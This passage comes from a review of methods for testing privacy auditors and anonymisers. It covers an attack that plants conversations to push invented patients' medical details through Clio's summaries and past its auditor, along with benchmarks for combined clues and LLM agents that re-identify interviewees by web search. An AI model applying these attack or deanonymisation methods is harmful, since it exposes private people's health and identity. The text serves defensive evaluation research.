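| Auditing model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Models from four families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Private texts flagged | At least 600 | 0 |

Both results can be correct because they concern different kinds of leak. The auditor's sensitivity in practice depends on how common each kind is. If 90% of real leaks resembled the inserted details and 10% resembled the medical summaries, an auditor that caught 96% of the first group and none of the second would catch 86% of all leaks. With an even split, it would catch 48%. Neither team measured the real proportions, so neither 98% nor 0% is a good estimate of how the auditor performs on Clio's ordinary output.

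### Objections to the test on known leaks

Annamalai and colleagues invented the patients in the test, building each one from a synthetic database of patient records covering 47 diseases, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the patient's conversation. They say that attacking real users would have been unethical, and they print real medical chats from WildChat beside their own to show how similar they are. They also argue that a privacy system has to protect unusual users as well as typical ones. Using invented patients does little to weaken a test of the auditor, because the auditor sees only the words of a summary, and those words would be the same if the patient existed. But it makes it impossible to count how many real people a summary fits.

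A stronger objection is that an attacker had influenced the summaries by planting conversations, which Anthropic regards as impractical. Clio normally describes what many conversations have in common, so a summary containing one patient's details should be rare, but the test does not measure how rare. Desfontaines was surprised that the auditors failed so completely, but also noted that the experiments took place in lab conditions.

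Annamalai and colleagues reply that a privacy audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger adversary than the most practical one. This is a good argument for the auditor, because its job is to catch the failures of earlier stages. It should therefore be tested on summaries in which those stages have failed, even if such failures are rare. The test also used only summaries that openly mentioned the patient's age, gender or symptoms. Annamalai and colleagues developed a version of the attack that hides the patient's details behind an innocent-looking description, but they left it out of this test.

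The attack may still have affected the wording in a way that made the auditor more lenient. An evaluator could rule this out by writing summaries with the same facts by hand and having the auditor rate those too.

The models also differed from Clio's. Clio's original summarizer and auditor both ran on a June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired by the time of the attack. The 98% and the 0% therefore come from the same instructions run on different models. Annamalai and colleagues say they wanted to examine the general approach, not only one configuration. Every auditor they tried gave the same result, so the cause is more likely to be the instructions or the general approach than a quirk of one model. Still, the comparison would be cleaner if the newer models were also run on Clio's 1,237 examples, to check whether they catch inserted names as reliably as the original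 did.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the overall risk from such attacks but questioned whether this one was feasible. The company said it was exploring several improvements, including better filters for sensitive content when Clio summarises a conversation and when it describes a cluster. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that better filters will be enough without a formal guarantee such as differential privacy.

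### Whether a disease counts as private information

The hardest objection to answer is that the auditor may have made no mistake. Tamkin and colleagues define private information as anything that could identify a person, a small group of people (such as a village of 100 or a business of 15) or a specific organisation. A summary about a man of 47 with lung cancer does not obviously meet that definition. A country of 60 million has about 390,000 men of that age. If 1 in 1,000 of them has lung cancer, the summary fits about 390 men, and a stranger could not tell which of them it describes.

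Annamalai and colleagues respond that Clio's prompt ends its list of personal information with "and so on", so the list was never meant to be complete. They add that Clio's use of clustering and several layers of protection implies a broad idea of privacy. They also say that the Clio paper explicitly extends its claim to age, gender and disease. This last argument goes too far, because the paper's definition mentions none of the three, and the prompt's example about suicidal thoughts suggests that its makers were willing to publish sensitive health topics without a name attached.

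Their remaining argument rests on an experiment with details that the prompt clearly does cover. They invented 100 coding conversations, each containing a company's name and an API key (a secret code that gives access to an online service). The adversary knew the company and the kind of app, and extracted the key in 56% of cases. This is good evidence that Clio's earlier stages can leak information that is private by any definition. It doesn't show whether the auditor fails, because they report auditor ratings only for the medical summaries. The auditor is prompted to look for company names and unique identifiers, so it might well have flagged the coding summaries.

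Anthropic has since broadened its definition. Its 2026 threat model covers attribute disclosure, such as inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition. Under this definition, a disease is clearly private if the adversary can tell whose it is. The adversary in the CLIOPATRA test could, because they already knew the patient's age, gender and symptoms and only had to recognise the matching summary.

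The remaining disagreement is about what an adversary may plausibly know. Annamalai and colleagues suggest that an adversary might find a patient's symptoms online or learn them from a friend. Symptoms posted online would fall within Anthropic's limit on outside knowledge, but those known only to a friend might not.

The same 163 verdicts can therefore be mostly right or entirely wrong, depending on the standard used to judge them. Under the 2024 scale, a 4 is defensible for a summary that identifies someone only "given the right context", and Clio publishes anything rated 4. The 94 ratings of 5 are harder to defend, because an exact age is a specific detail, but Clio publishes those too. Under the 2026 threat model, in which the adversary has read about the patient's symptoms, the auditor should have removed all 163.

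This suggests a problem with the instructions as well as the model. According to Anthropic's threat model, the prompts now in use are substantially the same as those from 2024. If that includes the auditor's prompt, the auditor is applying an older, narrower definition of privacy than the one Anthropic uses for its releases. Anthropic could measure the effect by adding the new definition to the prompt, with a few examples of people who are identifiable without a name, and repeating both tests.

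## Testing whether detectors find clues that reveal something only together

The test on 163 medical summaries doesn't show whether models can combine clues, because the summaries named the disease. To find out, an evaluator needs texts that never state the private fact but contain several details that together point to it.

*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from researchers in Singapore, consists of 5,000 invented messages, most of which contain clues that reveal something only together. In its opening example, a guest asks an accommodation provider for "a juice box by the bed", a fridge that stays cold and a list of carbohydrate counts. The guest never mentions diabetes, and plenty of people might make any one of these requests. Together, the requests suggest that the guest treats low blood sugar with juice, keeps insulin in the fridge and counts carbohydrates to work out the dose.

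The idea that clues can reveal something only together predates the benchmark. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, call it the "mosaic effect" and look for it in the web searches of AI research agents. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, describe "evidence chains" of cues that work jointly. The Singapore team added an answer key, so an evaluator can check whether a tool found the right cues. The team calls the tools under test detectors. These auditors have a harder task than Clio's because they must quote the cues that work together and name the attribute those cues reveal.

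### Weak alone, revealing together

The benchmark covers eight attributes: age, gender, nationality, education, occupation, income, relationship status and health. A quasi-evidence group is a set of two to four cues in one message that together reveal one of these attributes, even though no single cue does so alone.

A language model called the verifier, Claude Opus 4.8, decides what qualifies. It reads only the cues, receives the true answer, and states how confident a reader of those cues could be in that answer. The team then rescales the confidence so that 0 means chance and 1 means certainty:

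score = (confidence − chance) / (1 − chance)

Each cue must score above 0 but below 0.45 by itself, and the whole group must score at least 0.50. For health, the team sets chance at 14%, so scores of 0.45 and 0.50 correspond to confidence of about 53% and 57%. Suppose the verifier's confidence in diabetes is 30% for the juice, 35% for the fridge, 40% for the carbohydrate counts and 80% for all three together. The cues then score 0.19, 0.24 and 0.30, and the group scores 0.77, so the group qualifies.

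The two limits are close together, so a cue scoring 0.44 in a group scoring 0.50 would also qualify. Most cues score much lower, and the median is 0.24. The standard for "revealing" is also modest. If the verifier's confidence is accurate, an adversary who acted on an inference at the lower limit for health would be wrong about four times in ten.

The accuracy of a model's stated confidence depends on the model. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. Five scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier version of the verifier, was one of the two best, and it tended to understate its confidence. This is mildly reassuring, though answering multiple-choice questions is a different task from guessing a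 stranger's illness. Models from three other families also rechecked 500 of the groups, and each rated more than 80% as revealing.

The benchmark would exclude the running example about the teacher. A reader might infer menopause from "she", "47" and "night sweats", but the team discards any cue that reveals a second attribute, and "she" reveals gender while "47" states an age. The benchmark therefore omits the most obvious indirect identifiers.

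It also tests attribute inference, not re-identification. A perfect score would show that a detector notices hints of diabetes, but not that it can tell whether a text fits three people or 3,000. An evaluator could adapt the definition by replacing the verifier's confidence with the number of people who fit the text. The teacher's three clues would then qualify, because only the combination leaves a handful of people.

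### Building the clues before the text

Language models tend to make hidden clues too obvious. When GPT-5.5 invented the clues and wrote the message in one step, only 111 of 200 messages passed the team's quality check. The most common problem in the other 89 was that a single clue revealed the answer on its own.

The team therefore reversed the order:

1. The team pairs an invented sender with one of 20 situations, such as a restaurant booking or a rental application, and randomly picks which attributes the message will reveal.
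2. GPT-5.5 proposes eight cues for each attribute without stating the answer or an obvious synonym.
3. The verifier scores every cue separately and discards those that reveal too much or nothing at all.
4. The verifier scores pairs of the remaining cues, then tries adding a third and a fourth. It keeps groups that reach 0.50.
5. GPT-5.5 writes a message that contains each cue word for word, exactly once. Some groups sit in neighbouring sentences, and others are spread from the opening to the close.

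A panel of models then checks the finished message, partly by masking the cues and looking for anything else that identifies the sender. This method got 156 of 200 messages accepted. A version without this check got 147, so most of the improvement came from choosing the cues first. The difference of nine messages could easily be chance.

Planted details can sound out of place, and a detector might find them for that reason alone. As a control, each message also contains two to four distractors, which look private but reveal nothing true about the sender. A detector that just selects odd-sounding phrases will select these too. GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest-scoring model, selected only 2% of them.

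The planting did leave traces, which the team tested for with a simple program that ignores meaning and ranks sentences by features such as length, position and punctuation. When it kept 40% of the sentences, the program captured every cue in 40% of the groups, compared with 12% for a random selection. But it captured distractors nearly as often as cues, and the large commercial models did almost as well on the groups that it missed, so their success owes little to these traces.

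### KEEP, HIDE and NEUTRAL

Every message comes with a policy that gives each attribute one of three labels. KEEP means the sender intends to share it, HIDE means the message must not reveal it, and NEUTRAL means the sender doesn't mind either way. The guest with diabetes would probably choose HIDE for health when writing to the accommodation provider and KEEP when writing to a clinic. A detector should report only the groups that reveal a HIDE attribute, which make up 39% of all groups.

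The policy serves as a partial threat model because it defines which outcomes count as harm for a particular reader. To test whether models use the policy, the team changed the labels on 500 messages but not the text. The four commercial models in this test dropped 95–99% of their findings about attributes that no longer had the HIDE label. The median small model dropped 69%. An operator who writes a threat model into an auditor's prompt can therefore expect a large model to apply it fairly consistently, at least when it is as explicit as these labels.

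### How the score works

The team compares each finding with the answer key and gives it credit between 0 and 1:

credit = (share of the group's cues found)² × (share of quoted phrases that belong to the group) × (1 for the right attribute, otherwise 0)

Suppose a detector reports that the guest's message reveals a health condition, and quotes the juice box and the fridge but not the carbohydrate counts. It found two of three cues, named the right attribute and added nothing irrelevant, so it scores (2/3)², or about 0.44, the same 4/9 as in the paper's worked example. A detector that quotes all three cues and one unrelated phrase scores 0.75, so leaving out a cue lowers the score more than adding an unrelated phrase.

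The main score combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × 2C / (D + N)

C is the total credit, D is the number of findings and N is the number of HIDE groups. Findings that expose KEEP information count twice in D, because false alarms about facts the sender means to share are especially annoying. If the guest's message has one HIDE group and the detector makes only the finding above, the detector scores 44. If it also reports an attribute labelled KEEP, its score falls to 22.

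This score is much stricter than sensitivity. A detector that found two of three cues in every message would score 44 out of 100, even though it would flag every leaking message, which is all some operators need. The squared term can also give a good answer a low score. Of the four-cue groups whose construction the team traced, 63% already revealed the attribute with three cues, yet a detector that quotes those three earns only 0.56 out of 1.

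The team therefore rescored every model, giving full credit for any set of cues that was revealing by itself. The best small model rose only from 24.2 to 27.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 75.4 to 77.3, so strict marking doesn't explain the gap between them.

### What the language models found

Each model received the message, the policy, the sender's profile and three solved examples. The table shows the five commercial models and the best open model in two size ranges.

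| Model | Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.4 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 71.8 | 85.3 | 61.9 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 64.3 |
| Grok-4.5 | 64.5 | 71.2 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.8 | 64.6 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B (best of 24–32 billion parameters) | 46.0 | 51.3 | 41.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B (best up to 14 billion) | 24.2 | 20.6 | 29.3 |

Large models can combine clues when a prompt asks them to. The zero out of 163 for Clio's auditor prompt therefore looks more like a fault in the instructions than a limit of the technology, although the tasks differ. Claude-Opus-5 scored 67.9 with the solved examples and 45.0 without them, which supports adding examples of private text that contains no names to Clio's prompt.

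The team counts models of up to 14 billion parameters as small enough for a sender to run on an ordinary graphics card, without passing the message to an outside company. Of the 17 configurations of these models, 14 missed every part of more than 75% of the HIDE groups.

Average recall for the commercial models varied widely by attribute, from 76.5 for education to 33.9 for income. Income may be hard because the same holiday or car fits several income bands. Recall fell only slightly when the cues were at opposite ends of the message.

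The ranking of the top three models is somewhat suspect. GPT-5.5 wrote the messages, a Claude model verified the cues and a Gemini model helped to judge the results, and newer models from the same three families took the top three places. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found that tests written by a language model favour that model. In their translation experiments, each model ranked first on its own benchmark. However, the bias was small with English prompts and did not distort rankings when the gap in quality was large. The difference between 75 and 68 may therefore not be real, though the difference between 75 and 24 probably is.

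Bias could also have affected which messages entered the benchmark, because GPT-5.5 was one of the two main judges of text it had written. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges tend to give higher scores to text from models in their own families. Four of the benchmark's authors audited 400 accepted messages, with two of them reviewing each message. From this audit, the team estimates that a reviewer would find no serious fault in 82% of accepted messages.

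Both reviewers judged the full group revealing in only 77% of cases, even though they had seen the model judges' verdicts before giving their final answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall was 80.5 on groups that both reviewers confirmed and 65.1 on disputed ones, so some of its apparent misses may be groups that reveal very little.

### Why existing detectors scored almost nothing

The team also ran seven existing privacy detectors, adapting their output to the benchmark's format. All of them scored below 10. The table shows the share of HIDE cues that each one found before any grouping. Three of the tools also had a version with a language model grouping their findings, and the last column gives the better result.

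| Detector | HIDE cues found | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| GLiNER2-PII | 0.2% | 0.0 |
| Presidio | 0.9% | 0.0 |
| MemPrivacy-4B | 1.0% | 0.4 |
| Contextual Privacy | 20.1% | 0.0 |
| CAPID-8B | 27.1% | 3.9 |
| PrivacyAnnotation | 27.4% | 6.2 |

The first three results were almost inevitable. The team designed the benchmark assuming that another tool had already removed names, addresses and other explicit identifiers, which are what Presidio, GLiNER2-PII and Privacy Filter are designed to detect. None of Privacy Filter's eight types matches any of the benchmark's eight attributes, so it would have scored zero whatever it marked. These zeros show that an operator can't rely on a tagger to catch hints of diabetes, but they don't measure how well the taggers detect explicit identifiers.

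Contextual Privacy scored zero partly because of the format. It found a fifth of the cues, but it doesn't name attributes, and a finding counts only if it names the right attribute.

CAPID-8B and PrivacyAnnotation are fairer comparisons, because both use language models to look for a broader range of personal information. They still missed nearly three-quarters of the cues, and no later step can group cues that a detector never found. But both ran on models with eight or nine billion parameters, and general-purpose models of that size also did badly, so a larger model with the same instructions might find many more cues.

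### How people did

The benchmark's four human reviewers each searched 50 messages for groups of clues that reveal something only together. They had the same profile and policy as the models. After submitting their answers, they saw Claude-Opus-5's findings and could revise their own.

| | Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 23.0 | 34.8 | 17.1 |
| Reviewers with the model's findings | 53.7 | 59.1 | 49.2 |
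| Claude-Opus-5 alone | 60.1 | 62.6 | 57.7 |

The model's help more than doubled the reviewers' score, but they would have scored higher by accepting its findings unchanged. The model found at least part of 94 of the 126 groups they were looking for. The reviewers rejected 14 of those 94 and added only 2 of the 32 the model had missed.

These reviewers were benchmark authors and researchers in language technology and privacy, so they knew what a quasi-evidence group was. Other people would probably do worse. However, the strict scoring lowers the score of a reviewer who notices that the guest has diabetes but quotes only two cues. Four people are too few to show how much reviewers differ.

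A larger study of the general public had similar results. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short invented comments, each of which revealed one of eight attributes. On average, participants recognised the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They recognised a revealed occupation only 21% of the time. Even after learning which attribute a comment revealed, they rewrote it safely in 28% of cases, compared with 50% for ChatGPT.

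In systems such as Anthropic's, staff review the clusters before release. A reviewer can catch a name that the auditor overlooked, but may well miss the same combinations of clues that the auditor missed, especially if they see its findings first.

### Training a small model for the task

Small models did badly with prompts alone, but much better with training. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on 3,500 of the messages and tested it on 1,000 messages from different senders. Its score rose from 7.7 to 79.8, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.6 on the same messages. For this part of the job, the obstacle seems to have been a lack of examples rather than model size, which Grötzner and Tippe had argued was the problem.

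The model's recall was 78.1 on groups whose cues never appeared in the training messages, so it did not simply memorise phrases. It also performed well in situations that the team had left out of training. But because the same process produced all of these messages, the model may have learned how GPT-5.5 hides clues as well as what clues reveal.

### Groups in text that people wrote

The team also looked for quasi-evidence groups in 700 real documents. It needed collections that it could redistribute and that included facts about the documents' authors. Most of the 49 collections it considered failed one requirement or the other.

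The first 500 documents, which included online debates and negotiations, yielded no group that the records could confirm. Another 200, made up of speeches in the US Congress and arguments before the Supreme Court, yielded 104 such groups. The quality check accepted 20 of these, rejected 31 and left 53 for human review. The pass rate could be from 19% to 70%, depending on how many of those 53 were accepted.

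All 20 accepted groups of cues revealed an occupation. In one, "Thank you, Senator Reid", "I rise today" and a mention of the Senate's opening prayer together suggest that the speaker is a US legislator. A legislator's occupation is already public, and public speeches are a poor guide to how often private messages contain such groups. The experiment shows that the groups exist outside the benchmark but not how common they are, so an evaluator can't use a benchmark score to estimate the leaks in a real system.

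Four of the commercial models also searched the 20 accepted documents. Each reported an occupation for every document, and its cues overlapped with the marked group in 17 to 19 of them. Yet recall was only 17–19 out of 100, because the models found about half of the marked cues and completed the group with other genuine ones, such as a senator's reference to town-hall meetings. Real text can reveal the same fact through several sets of cues, so an evaluator who uses it should not expect a detector to return one particular set.

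The fine-tuned model lost its lead on this test and fell well behind the commercial models. Its output overlapped with the marked group in 9 to 12 of the 20 documents, compared with zero for the untrained version.

The invented messages also differ from the text that most auditors check. They average 628 words, which is long for a booking request, and at least one of the two main judges found the prose unnatural in half of them. A model-written summary is usually shorter and in the third person. It might drop the request for a juice box but keep the one for a fridge, leaving no revealing combination to find, or it might replace all three requests with "a guest with diabetes".

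### Knowing the answer in advance

Every model in these tests received the sender's true profile. When the profile lists the guest's diabetes, a detector only has to look for details that fit. Without the profile, it would have to identify diabetes as a possibility by picking out the juice, fridge and carbohydrate counts from all the other details in the message.

Some operators could supply a profile. A hospital that checks a discharge summary has the patient's record, and an app that checks outgoing messages could store the user's details. Clio's auditor has no profile because it reads a description of many strangers' conversations. The scores are probably too optimistic for an auditor like this.

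The recheck of 500 groups gives some idea of the difficulty. Shown only the cues and not the true answer, each of the three outside models named the right value for 67–71% of the groups, compared with about 20% by chance. For a fifth of the groups, none of the three did. An auditor would also have to find the right cues, which had already been picked out for these models. But an auditor doesn't need to name the exact illness. A warning that the message hints at some health condition would be enough for an operator to act on. Running the same messages through the same models without the profile would measure how much the profile helps.

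## Measuring what an attacker can still infer from text that passed

The tests so far compare an auditor's findings with an answer key, so they cover only clues that somebody marked or planted. An evaluator can instead give text that passed the audit to an attacker, usually a language model, and measure what the attacker recovers. If a tool removed only "since March" from the running passage, an attacker would still learn that the passage describes a 47-year-old woman who teaches at the village school.

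Attack tests measure residual leakage, the identifying or private information that someone can still recover from a text. Most published tests use text that an anonymiser has cleaned rather than text that an auditor has passed, but the method works for both because the attacker sees only the finished text.

### How RAT-Bench calculates risk

RAT-Bench, the benchmark from Krčo and colleagues, tests a tool in five steps:

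1. **Choose a person.** The team takes a record from a US census survey and picks five of nine indirect identifiers: state, gender, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. It keeps the record only if someone who knew all five would have more than a 90% chance of matching it to the right person in the US population.
2. **Write a text.** GPT-4.1 writes a medical appointment, a meeting or a chatbot conversation that reveals the five details. It may state them plainly ("I am divorced"), state them in a non-standard way ("I'm not married any more") or only imply them ("Things shifted after Amy and I split up"). The first two kinds of text also contain an invented direct identifier, such as a phone number.
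3. **Clean the text.** One of twelve tools anonymises it.
4. **Attack.** GPT-4.1 reads the cleaned text and guesses each detail.
5. **Calculate the risk.** If the attacker recovers the direct identifier, the risk is 1. Otherwise, a statistical model uses the correctly guessed details to estimate the chance of picking out the right person from the US population.

The attack succeeds if the risk is above the 0.2 threshold. Krčo and colleagues call this threshold lenient and cite UN guidance that puts the acceptable risk at 5% or lower. Changing the threshold had little effect on how the tools ranked.

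The last step weights each detail according to the others. Suppose the attacker correctly infers that a speaker is a divorced woman in California. Well over a million people fit that description, so the risk of identifying her is close to zero. Adding her exact date of birth might narrow the group to fewer than a hundred, and adding her occupation might narrow it to one or two.

The table shows the percentage of people re-identified from 100 texts at each level of difficulty.

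| Tool | Plain | Non-standard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Azure | 22 | 33 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 with the PII purifier prompt | 26 | 58 | 19 |
| Presidio | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| Average of the twelve tools | 44 | 69 | 28 |

When the texts stated everything plainly, the tools usually removed the direct identifier, and most of the remaining risk came from indirect ones. Non-standard wording made direct identifiers much harder to catch, especially for pattern-based tools. Azure had the lowest rates for stated details, partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. GPT-4.1 left more of the text intact.

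These rates do not apply to ordinary text, because the team chose people for their rare combinations of details and every text reveals five such details. The rates also depend on how many details a text reveals. Presidio's rate reached 60% when a text plainly stated nine indirect identifiers and no direct one.

### What 100 texts can establish

For a rate of 32% measured on 100 texts, the standard error is √(0.32 × 0.68 / 100), or 4.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 23% to 41%. Presidio's 30% for implied details and the 28% average for all twelve tools are both well within that range. The rate for one tagger, UniNER, was 37%, higher than the rate with no cleaning. UniNER is unlikely to have made people easier to identify, so the attacker's guesses probably vary from run to run.

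Because all the tools cleaned the same texts, an evaluator can compare results more precisely by counting how many people became unidentifiable after cleaning and how many became identifiable. If GPT-4.1's fall from 32% to 19% came from 13 people who became unidentifiable and none who became identifiable, it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

The 32% rate for uncleaned text is also surprisingly low because, by design, someone who worked out all five details could have re-identified nearly everyone. Either the texts hinted at the details too vaguely, or GPT-4.1 missed hints that a stronger attacker would catch. If GPT-4.1 missed them, all the rates for implied details are too low.

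The scoring can also overstate the risk, because it uses only the attacker's correct guesses. A real attacker who had the right job and date of birth but the wrong state would search among the wrong people. But the benchmark omits illnesses and distinctive events, which could identify someone to a neighbour.

### How much depends on the list of details

Krčo and colleagues also tested an iterative anonymiser, which repeatedly runs an inference attack on a text and rewrites the parts that revealed information about the person. It needs a list of the details to protect, and its results depended heavily on that list.

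| List given to the anonymiser | Plain | Non-standard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact 15 identifiers in the benchmark | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| The same 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

The anonymiser beat every other tool on plainly stated details when given the exact list, but with Presidio's list it did worse than Presidio itself, despite using far more computing power. An operator rarely knows in advance which details a text will contain, so the 2% is a best case. GPT-4.1 also served as both the anonymiser's internal attacker and the final attacker, so the text had already been anonymised against the same model that later tested it.

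Naming all 15 identifiers in the simpler PII purifier prompt also helped, but mainly with stated details. On 50 of the texts, the rate fell from 30% to 14% for stated details, but only from 18% to 16% for implied ones.

Clio's summarization prompt did much better, leaving 4% of people identifiable from stated details. It limits the summary to two sentences about the general topic, so most details disappear whether or not the model classifies them as private. Summaries may therefore be much safer than redacted transcripts for the details in this benchmark. The result doesn't cover diseases, which the attack on Clio recovered.

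### The Malaysian version

The risk from a detail depends on the local population, and identifiers take different forms in different countries. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the benchmark for Malaysia, using synthetic records modelled on Malaysian population data from 2000 and adding local identifiers such as national identity card numbers and pension fund numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the texts and also acted as the attacker. The table gives the percentage of people re-identified for some of the tools.

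| Tool | English, plain | English, non-standard | English, implied | Malay, plain | Malay, non-standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 100 | 91 | 35 | 100 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the PII purifier prompt | 21 | 24 | 7 | 20 | 37 |
| Presidio | 40 | 50 | 2 | 52 | 28 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 18 | 59 | 18 | 42 | 83 |

Privacy Filter did best on plain English but let through most people when the wording was non-standard, especially in Malay. Presidio's 28% on non-standard Malay is misleadingly good because the tool deleted so much that the text was barely usable. Its Malay output averaged 0.17 on a scale where 1 means unchanged text, compared with 0.92 for Claude Haiku.

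The clues in the first set of implied English texts were so weak that the attacker re-identified only 5% of people before any cleaning. The team strengthened the clues in 61 of the 100 texts by hand, which raised the rate to 35%. It left the equivalent Malay texts out of the main comparison because their rate was only 7%. If the team had attacked only the cleaned texts, a low rate caused by weak clues would have looked like the result of excellent anonymisation. Evaluators should therefore always attack the original text as well.

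Presidio reduced the rate for implied details from 35% to 2% here, but only from 32% to 30% in the US version. The difference may be because the strengthened clues relied on names of local places and institutions, which a tagger can find. If so, the 2% is weak evidence about clues in ordinary words, such as a description of someone's job.

### An attacker who already knows three facts

RAT-Bench's attacker knows nothing about the person in advance. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who already knows a few facts about the person, as a colleague or neighbour might. In the paper's example, the attacker knows that a woman attends a book club, sleeps in and has lost her job as a physical therapist. A cleaned medical dataset contains a record of a "young individual" who sleeps in, goes to a weekly social gathering and recently lost their job.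 The attacker links the record to the woman and learns that she uses marijuana.

The experiment followed the same steps on two datasets, one of medical exam questions about invented patients and one of real chatbot conversations from WildChat:

1. A language model splits each original record into single claims.
2. The team picks three claims at random and rewords them. These are the facts that the adversary knows.
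3. Search software looks for each fact in the cleaned dataset and chooses the record that matches the most facts.
4. A language model compares the chosen record with the original, claim by claim, and scores how much of the information is still there.

These are some of the results for the medical records.

| Cleaning method | Correct record found | Information still available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% |
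| Azure | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 70% | 67% |
| Iterative anonymiser | 54% | 47% |

Xin and colleagues emphasise that Azure left 74% of the information available. The figure was only 85% even for untouched records, partly because the search sometimes chose the wrong record. Azure therefore reduced the leakage by only 11 percentage points.

The adversary's success also depended on which three facts they knew. After Azure cleaned the records, the search found the right one 62% of the time from the first three claims, which usually included age, sex and the main complaint, and 82% of the time from the last three, which were often details such as lab results. An adversary may therefore do better with an unusual detail than with basic demographics, because cleaning tools are less likely to remove it.

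The measure weights every claim equally, so a normal lung examination counts as much as drug use. The 74% is a share of information, not of patients harmed. The test also assumes the adversary knows the person is in the dataset, which a real neighbour might only suspect.

Xin and colleagues also generated synthetic medical records with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. Only 8–10% of the information was still available, but the records were nearly useless. A model that used them to answer the exam questions got 41–42% right, compared with 44% with no patient notes.

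### Protecting everyone in the text

A hospital summary may mention a patient's daughter, and a court judgment usually mentions witnesses. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores the protection of each person separately. Its benchmark, SPIA, contains 144 court judgments and 531 short synthetic online texts, which together mention 1,712 people. A language model lists the people it can distinguish in a cleaned text, then infers facts about each one, such as age, occupation and nationality.

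SPIA reports two scores. For each person, *O* is the number of facts someone could infer from the original text, and *A* is the number the attacker still gets right after cleaning, with half a point for a partly correct answer.

collective protection = 1 − (total of *A*) / (total of *O*)

individual protection = the average of (1 − *A*/*O*) over all the people

Suppose the original text reveals ten facts about an applicant and two about a witness. After cleaning, the attacker recovers two of the applicant's facts and both of the witness's. Collective protection is 1 − 4/12, or 67%. Individual protection is only 40%, the average of 80% for the applicant and 0% for the witness.

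Longformer, the model that Pilán and colleagues trained on similar court judgments, masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers in SPIA's judgments. Yet its collective protection was only 33%, so the attacker still recovered about two-thirds of the facts.

Anonymisation that focuses on one person can leave others exposed. When the iterative anonymiser ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was told to protect the applicant, it protected 47% of the facts about the applicant but only 36% of the facts about everyone. A simpler prompt that told GPT-4.1 to redact listed types of personal information protected 67% of the facts about everyone. The pattern reversed in the short online texts, where protecting the author often protected others too. For example, changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" hides facts about both spouses. In longer documents, an auditor that looks only for clues about the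 patient may pass a text that exposes a relative.

SPIA probably understates protection somewhat. It doesn't subtract lucky guesses, and an attacker who assumes that a judge is male will often be right. The judgments are also public, so the attacking model may have seen some of them in training. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the scores give a person's sex and passport number equal weight.

### Attackers that search the web

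A language model with web search can look for the actual person. Anthropic unintentionally provided material for testing this in December 2025, when it published 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned published work. A model with web search matched six of the 24 to specific publications. Some of these publications were dissertations, whose single author must have been the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

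Other teams then attacked the same interviews. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, selected 33 scientists who discussed their past research. Their system named 11 of them and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up when checked. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, found 53, including cases where the attack narrowed the interviewee to a small group, such as a paper's authors.

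The rate is much higher for scientists because they described projects that also appear in public papers. All four teams had to check the matches by hand, without confirmation from participants, so the true number is unknown. The matches still show that redacting direct identifiers did not protect everyone.

Researchers can reliably check an attacker's inferences by starting with people whose names they know. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, summarised their posts and removed direct identifiers. The system correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Most anonymous users would be harder to identify, because the people in this test had not tried to hide.

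### Interviews with an answer key

For AgentDoxx, Wen and Li created synthetic interviews about 822 real people who had introduced themselves on a public Reddit forum. One language model extracted facts from web pages that each person had linked to, and a second model wrote an interview containing some of those facts. The researchers then removed names and other direct identifiers. Volunteers trying to tell the synthetic interviews from Anthropic's real ones were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing.

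The five most successful attackers each identified 47–48% of the people. Three open models identified 15–28% without searching the web, so blocking searches wouldn't remove the risk. When a person's name appeared in the search results, the attackers identified that person in 91% of cases.

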